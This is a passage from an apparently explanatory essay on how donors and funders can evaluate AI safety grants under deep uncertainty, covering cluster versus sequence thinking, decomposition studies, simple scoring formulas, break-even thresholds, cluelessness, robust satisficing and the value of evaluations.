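After these discounts, A's estimate falls to a quarter of its original value and B's falls to 1/8,000. B still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, and an estimate can easily be that large if it counts everyone who might one day live on other planets. The invented AI safety grant, at $250 per expected life saved against $4,000 for bed nets, is only 16 times better before discounting, so the same discounts would make bed nets the better choice by a factor of 125.

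A cluster thinker may do the same calculations and pick A. The estimate for A is good and fairly trustworthy, which counts strongly in its favour. The estimate for B is higher but too uncertain to count for much. A also has the better organisation, more expert support and a better record for charities of its kind, and the donor is fairly confident about all of these. The size of B's lead barely matters, because a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

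Both donors calculate expected values and consider the same facts, so this distinction differs from the one between numbers and gut feeling. Both will follow a calculation if it is robust enough. The cluster thinker may choose A without forming any view on how likely space settlement is.

### Why limit a single argument

Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one bad input can ruin a long chain of estimates. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support signing up for *cryonics*, freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. He gave each proposition a probability between 50% and 80%, so the product lies between 0.1% and 11%. If one of them deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked an eleventh condition that unlikely, the product would be at most about 1 in 750,000.

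Karnofsky expects such mistakes to make unusual actions look too good more often than too bad. In Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, people make the opposite mistake by assigning too low a probability to each stage. But if Hanson had given all ten propositions 50% when they deserved 100%, his answer would be only about a thousand times too low, whereas a single overlooked condition can make an estimate too high by any factor.

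The second argument comes from forecasting. Karnofsky argues that good forecasters combine many kinds of information and worry when their answer differs radically from everyone else's, citing Nate Silver's statistical forecasts and Philip Tetlock's research on political judgment. If one model in a system that combines several gave an output ten billion times the others', the most likely explanation would be a coding error.

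Karnofsky also asks what a drunk person should do with an argument that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Discounting the argument won't help much, because the person would be choosing the discount while drunk. A rule against taking extreme actions on uncertain grounds, however large the promised benefit, would help. Donors are in a better position than the drunk person, but Karnofsky thinks people easily overrate their own rationality. He adds that donors probably won't foresee most of a donation's effects, and that expert opinion and ordinary moral rules are better guides to those effects than a list of foreseen outcomes.

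### What calculation is better for

Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final choices but thought the world needed more sequence thinking. Writing out each step lets other people find mistakes, as a reader did with the forecast in Hazem's model. Sequence thinking also lets people reach conclusions that convention would block. Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas as naive chains of logic, including some views about which global catastrophes are most worrying, but later came to regard them as extremely important. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably been more useful for making staff clarify and debate their views than for ranking its top charities.

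Dickens likewise thinks that rough estimates of AI safety work are underrated, despite the disputes over their inputs. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Neel Nanda suggested stating assumptions first, then estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. Two donors could then agree on the conditional estimate and know that their disagreement was about the assumptions.

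### Scale, hidden weights and rationalisation

The most serious objection to cluster thinking is that some options are thousands of times better than others. Robert Wiblin, commenting on GiveWell's post, imagined a donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. The donor gives a space charity top marks for potential impact but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already has top marks, so the decision doesn't change. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated where the stakes are highest, so it could improve the typical result while lowering the average. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that someone maximising expected value could rationally react to the discovery in the same way.

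Who is right depends on how often extreme claims are true. Suppose many projects each claim to be 10,000 times as good as bed nets, and those whose claims are false achieve nothing. If one claim in 100 is true, the average project is 100 times as good as bed nets, even though bed nets do more good than 99% of the projects. If one claim in a million is true, the average project is a hundredth as good as bed nets. The share of true claims is a prior, and a donor who limits the weight of every extreme claim has in effect chosen a low prior without stating it.

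Nick Beckstead wanted a method that would let an imagined route to a nuclear meltdown outweigh several confident but trivial points about manners and company policy. Karnofsky answered that certainty only limits how much an argument can matter, so a moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high, but an extraordinarily uncertain one can matter only a little. This lets the meltdown outweigh the trivial points if it is reasonably plausible. For an AI safety grant, though, the whole decision may depend on whether the donor classes the estimate as moderately or extraordinarily uncertain.

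The result can also depend on how the donor counts perspectives. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that adding a slight variant of an existing model can change the combined answer a lot while providing almost no new information. Suppose a donor sees two points in favour of the invented grant (the calculation and the lack of other funders) and two in favour of bed nets (trial evidence and track record). Splitting "track record" into past results and past reliability would put bed nets ahead by three points to two, although the donor has learned nothing.

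Karnofsky also sketched a formal version, in which a model's weight falls with the square of its uncertainty. Beckstead tried it on two models of a bet, one giving a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other a value of 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives a combined value of 1,089, but if exactly one model is right and both are equally likely, the expected value is 5,500. Karnofsky defended 1,089 because the lower estimate has much less uncertainty. But the two estimates are about 90 standard deviations apart, which is far too much to blame on chance. Cotton-Barratt argued that when two models with such low uncertainty differ this radically, one of them is badly wrong. The donor should look for the mistake before combining them.

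Helen Toner noticed that cluster thinking can look a lot like rationalisation. Someone who responds to every refuted argument with a new one may be weighing many perspectives or defending a fixed conclusion. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other. Beckstead worried about rationalising this way himself, since a person with ten arguments can lose one and keep the same conclusion. People can also rationalise with a spreadsheet by adjusting the inputs until they like the answer, but they leave a record that others can check.

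Overall impressions are also subject to the optimizer's curse. Limiting the weight of uncertain numbers keeps the noisiest calculations from deciding which option ranks first, but reviewers can't correct their impressions for noise unless someone has recorded how wrong past impressions were.

### Estimating the parts or the whole

Karnofsky argued that when the inputs to a calculation are guesses, sequence thinking relies on intuition as much as cluster thinking does. But sequence thinking requires intuitions about things like the value of space settlement, and these may be worse than people's intuitions about the choice as a whole.

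MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by estimating its parts. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper. Some estimated a quantity directly, and others estimated several factors that multiply to give it. The table shows how many times too high or too low the typical answer was.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
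|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
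| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For the first six quantities, which are all in the millions or billions, working from parts reduced the error by a factor of almost five on average. For the four smaller quantities, it roughly doubled the error. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold, but that is the median difference between the two columns, not the factor by which the error shrank.

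They conclude that estimating in parts helps when the target is both extreme and very uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts aren't strongly correlated. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the last two conditions, because people disagreed as much about each part as about the whole and their errors weren't independent. One of the parts was the American population, which people typically misjudged by a factor of two, though a real forecaster could have looked it up.

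The hypothetical grant's effect, a one in two million chance of preventing catastrophe, is clearly extreme and uncertain. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have the same trouble with very small numbers as with very large ones, although their experiment tested only large ones. It is more doubtful that the other conditions hold. An evaluator can look up the grant's size and ask other funders about their plans, but nobody has a good sense of how much doubling safety work would reduce the risk. An evaluator's beliefs about AI can also shift the estimates of several factors in the same direction.

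A funder could check some of this by asking one group of reviewers to estimate the grant's effect directly and another to estimate the factors. If reviewers in the second group disagree with one another more than those in the first, both about the factors and about the product, splitting the question probably isn't helping. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a similar check, but they scored their participants' answers against published statistics, which are stronger evidence than agreement among reviewers.

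Working from parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. For people who worked from parts, the figures were 33% and 9%. Extreme numbers are also hard to proofread. Armstrong wrote in an earlier paper that 66.5 billion cards had been sent to a Philadelphia radio station, when the correct figure was 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the mistake.

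### Formulas against judges

Either a person or a formula can combine estimates of the parts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies that compared the two methods for predicting human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but they were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

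The formulas can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. He put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments.

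The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56. The comparison also leaves out the applicants the committee turned down, which probably makes the committee's judgment look worse than it was. But equal weights beat the average judge in the four other studies Dawes lists. For predicting first-year grades, for example, the equal-weight formula had a correlation of 0.60, while two groups of judges averaged 0.33 and 0.37.

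Dawes thinks this happens because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that used the recorded features did. The exact weights in a formula matter surprisingly little. If two factors are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double and one that counts the second double still produce scores with a correlation of 0.8.

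This evidence favours formulas over unaided judgment, but it doesn't favour raw expected value. Dawes's method of adding factors on a common scale limits how much any one of them can count, much as cluster thinking does. Multiplying lets the factor that varies most between proposals dominate. If estimates of tractability differ 1,000-fold between proposals and estimates of the team's ability differ twofold, multiplying them ranks the proposals almost entirely by tractability, whereas adding scores on a common scale counts both equally. Adding is better if the 1,000-fold differences are mostly noise, but worse if they are real.

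A funder could therefore do cluster thinking openly, by scoring each proposal on a few factors and publishing the weights. Dawes describes how this method settled a dispute in Denver in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three aims, which every side accepted. Donors who disagree about AI are unlikely to find a grant that is best on every factor, but they could still separate the question of what they want from the technical question of which proposal provides it.

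### When nobody learns the answer

Dawes saw no reason why judges would predict important long-term outcomes better than formulas, and nobody had produced an example in 25 years. He expected critics to suggest that they might, since grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes. He recommended equal weights even when the outcome can't be measured, such as when an admissions committee hopes to pick students who will have fulfilling careers.

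That advice requires knowing whether each factor is good or bad. High test scores almost certainly don't count against a student, but people disagree about the direction of some factors in AI safety. A close relationship with an AI company may help a research group get its methods adopted, or may lead the group to speed up dangerous development. Dawes's reassurance about weights doesn't cover mistakes about direction. If a formula adds two unrelated factors and gets the direction of one wrong, its correlation with the correct formula drops from 1 to 0.

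Karnofsky's evidence from forecasting has a similar weakness. Election forecasters can learn from past elections which models to trust, but donors have no record of AI catastrophes from which to learn how much weight to give expert opinion or a calculation. The experiments are a better guide to nearer-term outcomes, such as whether a group will hire the people it needs or whether a government will use its research.

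Funders could test this on their own grants. Before each grant, reviewers would give an overall rating and separate scores for a few factors, and two years later the funder would check which had predicted the results better. The comparison should include only projects that received money, because the money itself helps them succeed. Dawes warns of the same problem in admissions, where officers who see a student do well may credit their own judgment for what the programme achieved.

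### How funders say they decide

Coefficient Giving emphasises speed and staff judgment. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving grew by over 50% that year, and that it aims to grow significantly again in 2026 without becoming too bureaucratic or losing the ability to make big decisions quickly. Its AI staff have also been shifting from an open call for proposals to developing strategy and recruiting people to carry it out. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, this takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient closed the call to make room for it, though it would rather have the staff to do both.

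Detailed estimates take staff time that could go to making other grants. A new grantmaker who directs $30 million a year over 2,000 working hours directs $15,000 an hour. Spending ten hours on a model would therefore displace $150,000 of other grants, if those grants would not happen without the grantmaker's time. To be worth the time, the model would need to improve a $1 million grant by about 15%, but a $10 million grant by only 1.5%. Funders should therefore save detailed models for their largest grants, unless they can reuse a model for many similar proposals.

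Some funders, including Longview, use cost-effectiveness estimates. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Austin Chen of Manifund compared AI safety funding to early-stage venture investing. Early-stage investors bet on unproven teams and ideas, while analysts of listed companies have plenty of data. According to NunoSempere, the Long-Term Future Fund spent about an hour on each grant, which would have left little time to build a model.

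The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used a more formal procedure called the S-process. Several recommenders each rate numerically how valuable successive amounts of money would be for each applicant, and software turns those ratings into proposed grants. This makes the recommenders' priorities explicit without asking anyone to estimate basis points of risk. The software combines different people's views, but each recommender still has to weigh an applicant's strengths and weaknesses unaided, which Dawes found people do badly.

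## Which funding decisions hold when key inputs cannot be verified

A funder doesn't need an accurate estimate if the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. *Break-even analysis* tests this by calculating how far an input would have to move to change the decision. The hypothetical $1 million grant, at $250 per expected life saved, is more cost-effective than bed nets at $4,000 unless the estimate of lives saved is at least 16 times too high. That would be the case if the chance of catastrophe were about 0.6% instead of 10%, or if the chance that the work would not happen without the grant were about 3% instead of 50%.

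Checking one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is, because errors in several inputs can multiply. If each of the grant's four uncertain factors were double its true value, the estimate would be 16 times too high.

### What the two price thresholds test

NunoSempere applies break-even reasoning to grants in general, proposing that a funder should pay eagerly below $5.4 million per basis point of reduction in the probability of catastrophe and refuse above $3 billion. For a $1 million grant, this means paying eagerly if the grant lowers the probability by more than 1 in 54,000 and refusing if it lowers the probability by less than 1 in 30 million. The invented grant, at 1 in 2 million, lies between the two, so the thresholds don't settle whether to fund it.

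The eager price comes from dividing $3 billion to $15 billion of available money by a risk of 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The community should gladly pay that price, because spending everything it had to eliminate the risk would be a good outcome. But the funding figures are several years old, and more money would justify a higher price. The $5.4 million per basis point is also an average. Funders would presumably buy the cheapest reductions first, so the last basis points would cost more than that.

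The size of the risk matters less here than it seems to. If a grant removes a fixed share of whatever risk exists, the test becomes:

share of the risk removed ≥ share of the available money spent

The hypothetical $1 million grant spends between 1/15,000 and 1/3,000 of the money but removes only 1/200,000 of the risk, so it fails the funding threshold whether the total risk is 1% or 30%. A funder who believes the risk is 1% still needs to recalculate the threshold, which becomes $30 million to $150 million per basis point of risk removed.

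For the refusal price, NunoSempere imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed. But even 100 million people is only about one person in 80, so the project is far from mobilising all of humanity. And if the risk started at 10%, the same project would cost $32 billion per basis point. NunoSempere concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't logically bind a small donor, and treats a higher price as a warning sign of gross inefficiency.

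The two headline figures also use different averages, since the $5.4 million is a mean and the $3 billion is roughly a median. The mean refusal price is $6.6 billion, at which a $1 million grant would pass with a reduction of 1 in 66 million.

The refusal price of $3.2 billion per basis point of extinction risk happens to be close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets. One basis point is 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today, so the refusal price is $4,000 per life. A funder who counts only people alive today would therefore reject almost the same grants using either the refusal price or the comparison with bed nets.

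### Three decisions that need different evidence

A grant can be better than bed nets and still be a poor choice for an AI safety funder. The invented grant is 16 times as cost-effective as bed nets, but it costs over seven times as much per basis point as NunoSempere's median estimate for technical safety research. He suspects that confusing these two comparisons has inflated valuations of work on extinction risk. As an analogy, he would pay at least $6,000 for headphones if he had no other option, but he can buy excellent ones for under $500.

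The table compares the invented grant with the similar grant whose work has an 80% chance of not happening without the funding. It shows each grant's cost per expected life saved if the inputs shared by both estimates, such as the probability of catastrophe, are too high.

| Option | Shared inputs correct | 10 times too high | 30 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grant | $250 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
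| Similar grant | $156 | $1,560 | $4,690 |
| Bed nets | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The shared error does not affect the comparison between the two grants, since the similar one is 1.6 times as cost-effective in every column, but it makes bed nets the best choice in the last column. A funder who has already committed money to AI safety can therefore tolerate much more doubt about the overall risk than a donor who is still choosing a cause.

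When the choice is instead between making a grant and not spending money that has no other use, any grant with a positive expected effect is worth making, however small the effect. The break-even figures so far are based on the assumption that the expected effect is positive. An error about the sign doesn't cancel out even when two projects are compared. If safety work in general speeds up dangerous AI, a grant that looks 1.6 times as good as another does 1.6 times as much harm.

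### Why a large estimate gives little protection against harm

Hazem lists beliefs that could justify rejecting a career in AI safety, but omits the belief that the work does harm, which could be reason enough by itself.

The table gives the chance of harm at which the invented grant stops being worth funding.

| Harm relative to the promised benefit | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with bed nets |
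|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 47% |
| Three times as large | 25% | 23% |
| Ten times as large | 9.1% | 8.5% |

The two columns are almost the same. If the grant looked a thousand times as good as bed nets instead of 16 times, the 47% would rise only to just under 50%. Raising the assumed stakes increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit, so a bigger estimate barely changes how much doubt a funder can accept about whether the grant helps or harms.

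NunoSempere suggests that funders could restrict themselves to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. They could also accept that some grants will turn out to be harmful. Mo Putera, commenting on Hazem's post, thought that anyone risk-averse should prioritize resolving the uncertainty about whether the impact is positive or negative. But a funder may have no agreed way to quantify that uncertainty.

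### Cluelessness and ranges of probability

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two reasons why people can't tell whether an action will do good overall. The first is *simple* cluelessness. For example, helping an old woman across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. These side effects may be far larger than the benefit to the woman. But there is no more reason to expect good side effects from helping than from walking on, so Greaves argues that they cancel in expected value.

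*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are serious arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is charity that prevents child deaths, which may change the size of the population. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few, but this disagreement is no reason to treat the two sides as equally likely. A donor therefore can't escape the problem by switching from AI safety to bed nets. Greaves notes that some people respond by giving much less than they otherwise would, in case their donations are wasted or harmful.

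*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

A funder can represent complex cluelessness with *imprecise probabilities*, which means using every probability the evidence allows instead of choosing one. Suppose a funder can support either a publicity campaign about AI or a research group. The campaign removes 10 units of risk per $1 million if publicity helps, but adds 10 if it backfires. The research removes 2 units if publicity helps and 6 if it backfires, because the research is more useful when AI companies are racing. The campaign has the higher expected value if the chance of backfire is below about 33%, but the funder can say only that it is between 20% and 40%.

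| Decision rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Use a best guess of 30% and maximise expected value | Campaign (4 units against 3.2) |
| Allow any option that no other option beats at every probability in the range | Either |
| Allow only an option that no other option beats at any probability in the range | Neither |
| Choose the option that is best over most of the range | Campaign |
| Choose the option that is acceptable (at least 2.5 units) over most of the range | Research |

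Greaves finds the "either" and "neither" rules unsatisfying because they don't explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable. Both rules give the two options the same status, so the funder could toss a coin, as people happily do between equally good options. Greaves thinks it may be more accurate to say that there is no definite fact about which option is permissible, though this gives the funder no more help in choosing.

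Sceptics answer that the funder should settle on one probability and act on it, and Greaves accepts that they may be right. Carl Shulman argues that coarser probabilities lead to worse predictions and decisions. Geopolitical forecasts studied by Friedman and colleagues support his claim for events a few months away, but nobody has comparable evidence about catastrophes.

Another objection is that a funder who won't rank some options can end up losing money for nothing. Suppose the funder can't rank plans A and B, and so agrees to swap A for B. If the funder also can't rank B against A with $10,000 less, they may agree to a second swap, which returns them to plan A with $10,000 less. In *Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, DiGiovanni (2026) replies that this argument works only if the funder judges each choice without regard to earlier ones. A funder who remembers starting with plan A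 can refuse the second swap.

### Settling for good enough

The last rule in the table is a form of *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that performs acceptably across the widest range of plausible assumptions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed methods for applying it to long-term policy. In one study of climate policy, they compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the future.

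*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether this is a good rule when the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities. The rule is attractive because a policy that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well. In the example, the campaign is best over two-thirds of the range but meets the 2.5-unit standard over only seven-eighths of it, while the research meets the standard over the whole range.

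A critic can object that measuring how much of the range favours each option reintroduces precise probabilities. If every value between 20% and 40% counts equally, their average is 30%, and the funder could have picked the campaign by maximising expected value with that figure. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the values may not be competing guesses at one correct probability, in which case averaging them makes no sense. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they find the objection harder to answer when the range consists of possible futures, since exactly one future will happen.

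Mogensen and Thorstad also draw on voting to explain why a funder should count the assumptions under which an option is acceptable, rather than those under which it is best. Suppose the campaign comes in two nearly identical versions, each slightly better than the other over half of the values where the campaign wins. Each version is then best over only a third of the range, the same as the research, although nothing important has changed. Counting acceptable options avoids this problem if the standard is fixed in advance. They reach no firm conclusion, because other voting methods might do better. The approach also has no record of success, since nobody has yet observed the long-run results of decisions made this way.

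The standard is a judgment. If it were 3 units instead of 2.5, the campaign and the research would each be acceptable over three-quarters of the range. A funder should therefore set the standard before seeing the results.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

The campaign example assumes that the funder knows everything that could happen. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that nobody trying to improve the whole future knows this. People haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes, and they describe others, such as "misaligned AI takes over", too vaguely to value. He calls this *unawareness*. In his view, one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and if neither strategy meets that test, the funder should suspend judgment.

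DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. He made up the numbers to show how little the evidence rules out. In one case, the work lowers the chance of a future run by rogue AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of one run by benevolent humans by 1 point. Most of the remaining probability goes to other outcomes, which he values at zero.

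If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent human future is worth 2.0, the work has an expected value of +0.0058. If the human future is worth 0.2 instead, the expected value is −0.0122. The work breaks even when the human future is worth 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI future. In another pair of cases, the expected value is +0.0005 if the work makes rogue AI slightly less likely, and −0.0045 if the work makes it slightly more likely, perhaps by making companies complacent.

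A funder who is sure that losing control to AI would be worse than any likely alternative can dismiss the first pair of cases. The second pair is harder to dismiss because it matters even to a funder who only wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades.

DiGiovanni concludes that the total consequences give funders no reason to prefer one grant to another, or to prefer any grant to none. He doesn't conclude that they should stop supporting AI safety, and they can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. A funder who thinks it is legitimate to set aside consequences that nobody can weigh should arguably favour causes with nearer-term benefits.

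Critics have attacked several parts of this argument:

- Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that the uncertainty is so wide. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which work on AI risk saves less than one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work can backfire.
- MacAskill argues that some unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which are larger is no reason to treat them as exactly equal.
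- Gregory Lewis argues that people's guesses need only be slightly better than chance, as they are in forecasting world politics. DiGiovanni replies that success with near-term events is weak evidence about the far future, and that it is unclear how to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities people happen to notice.
- Richard Ngo points out that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen outcomes. DiGiovanni answers that people understand those situations much better and have often succeeded in similar ones.

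Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays. The judges gave Elliott Thornley the $2,500 first prize but chose not to award an additional prize of up to $50,000. This outcome is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

Ngo's objection seems the most useful to a funder because it treats unawareness as a matter of degree. People have a fair idea of what happens when a fellowship trains 20 researchers, less idea of how those researchers will affect AI companies, and almost none of how AI companies will affect the next million years. A funder can compare how well two fellowships train researchers without claiming to know which is better for the whole future. But that comparison can't show whether either fellowship lowers the risk.

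### When an evaluation is worth its price

A funder can sometimes pay to reduce the uncertainty before deciding. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving as much as $2 million spent on the funder's next-best option, and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is $1.2 million, so without more information the funder should make the grant.

An evaluation that always gave the right answer would let the funder make the grant if it was good and spend the $1 million on the alternative if it wasn't. The expected value would then be:

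60% × $2 million + 40% × $1 million = $1.6 million

The evaluation would therefore be worth $400,000, far more than the $50,000 it would cost. The table shows how its value depends on its accuracy, meaning the chance that it identifies a good grant as good and a bad one as bad.

| Accuracy | Chance the grant is good after a negative finding | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $400,000 |
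| 80% | 27% | $200,000 |
| 65% | 45% | $50,000 |
| 60% | 50% | $0 |

If the evaluation is 60% accurate, a negative finding lowers the chance that the grant is good only to 50%. The grant's expected value is then $1 million, the same as the alternative's, so the funder has no reason to switch. The evaluation would change the funder's estimate, but it is worth nothing for this decision because no finding makes another choice better.

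Higher stakes can also make an evaluation useless. If a good grant achieved as much as $20 million spent on the alternative, a negative finding from an evaluation with 80% accuracy would still leave the grant with an expected value of about $5.5 million, so the funder would make the grant whatever the evaluation found. The same evaluation might be useful for choosing between two AI safety projects, because their values would be much closer.

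Break-even analysis shows which question is worth paying to investigate. An evaluator might spend $50,000 finding out whether another funder would have paid for the work, or whether AI companies plan to use it. An evaluation at that price cannot establish how much each doubling of safety work lowers the risk, so its accuracy on that question may be close to chance.

Under DiGiovanni's rule, a funder who can't rank all their options may have no reason to pay for more research, even if it would let them find a project that is better than doing nothing under every reasonable assumption. The rule gives them a reason only if that project is also better, under every reasonable assumption, than what they would otherwise have supported.

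### What diversification costs

Funders can also spread their money across several projects. If the chance of backfire is 30%, giving $10 million to the publicity campaign removes 40 units of risk in expectation. Splitting the money equally between the campaign and the research removes 36, a tenth less.

Splitting the budget can also raise the expected benefit if returns fall as a project grows. If the campaign's second $5 million achieved half as much as its first, funding only the campaign would remove 30 units, while the even split would still remove 36.

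A funder who is worried about doing harm may accept a lower expected benefit to avoid it. Spending all $10 million on the campaign has an expected benefit of 40 units but a 30% chance of adding 100 units of risk. Spending $3.75 million on the campaign and $6.25 million on the research lowers the expected benefit to 35 units but does no net harm even if publicity backfires. The difference in expected benefit depends on the 30% estimate, which is uncertain. If the true chance of backfire is 20%, the split has an expected benefit 20 units lower than the campaign alone, and if it is 40%, 10 units higher.

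Diversification works here because the research does best when the campaign does worst. Ten AI safety grants that rely on the same overestimate of the risk will all achieve less than expected, and only funding another cause protects against that. Diversification also does little to prevent total failure when every grant is very unlikely to succeed. A donor who splits $1 million between two projects like the invented grant still has only about a one in two million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

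Small donors have less reason to diversify than large ones. If other funders already support a mixture of projects, a donor with $10,000 can give it all to the most promising project and leave the field's mixture almost unchanged. A funder that supplies most of the field's money can't do this, because a wrong choice would misdirect most of that money.
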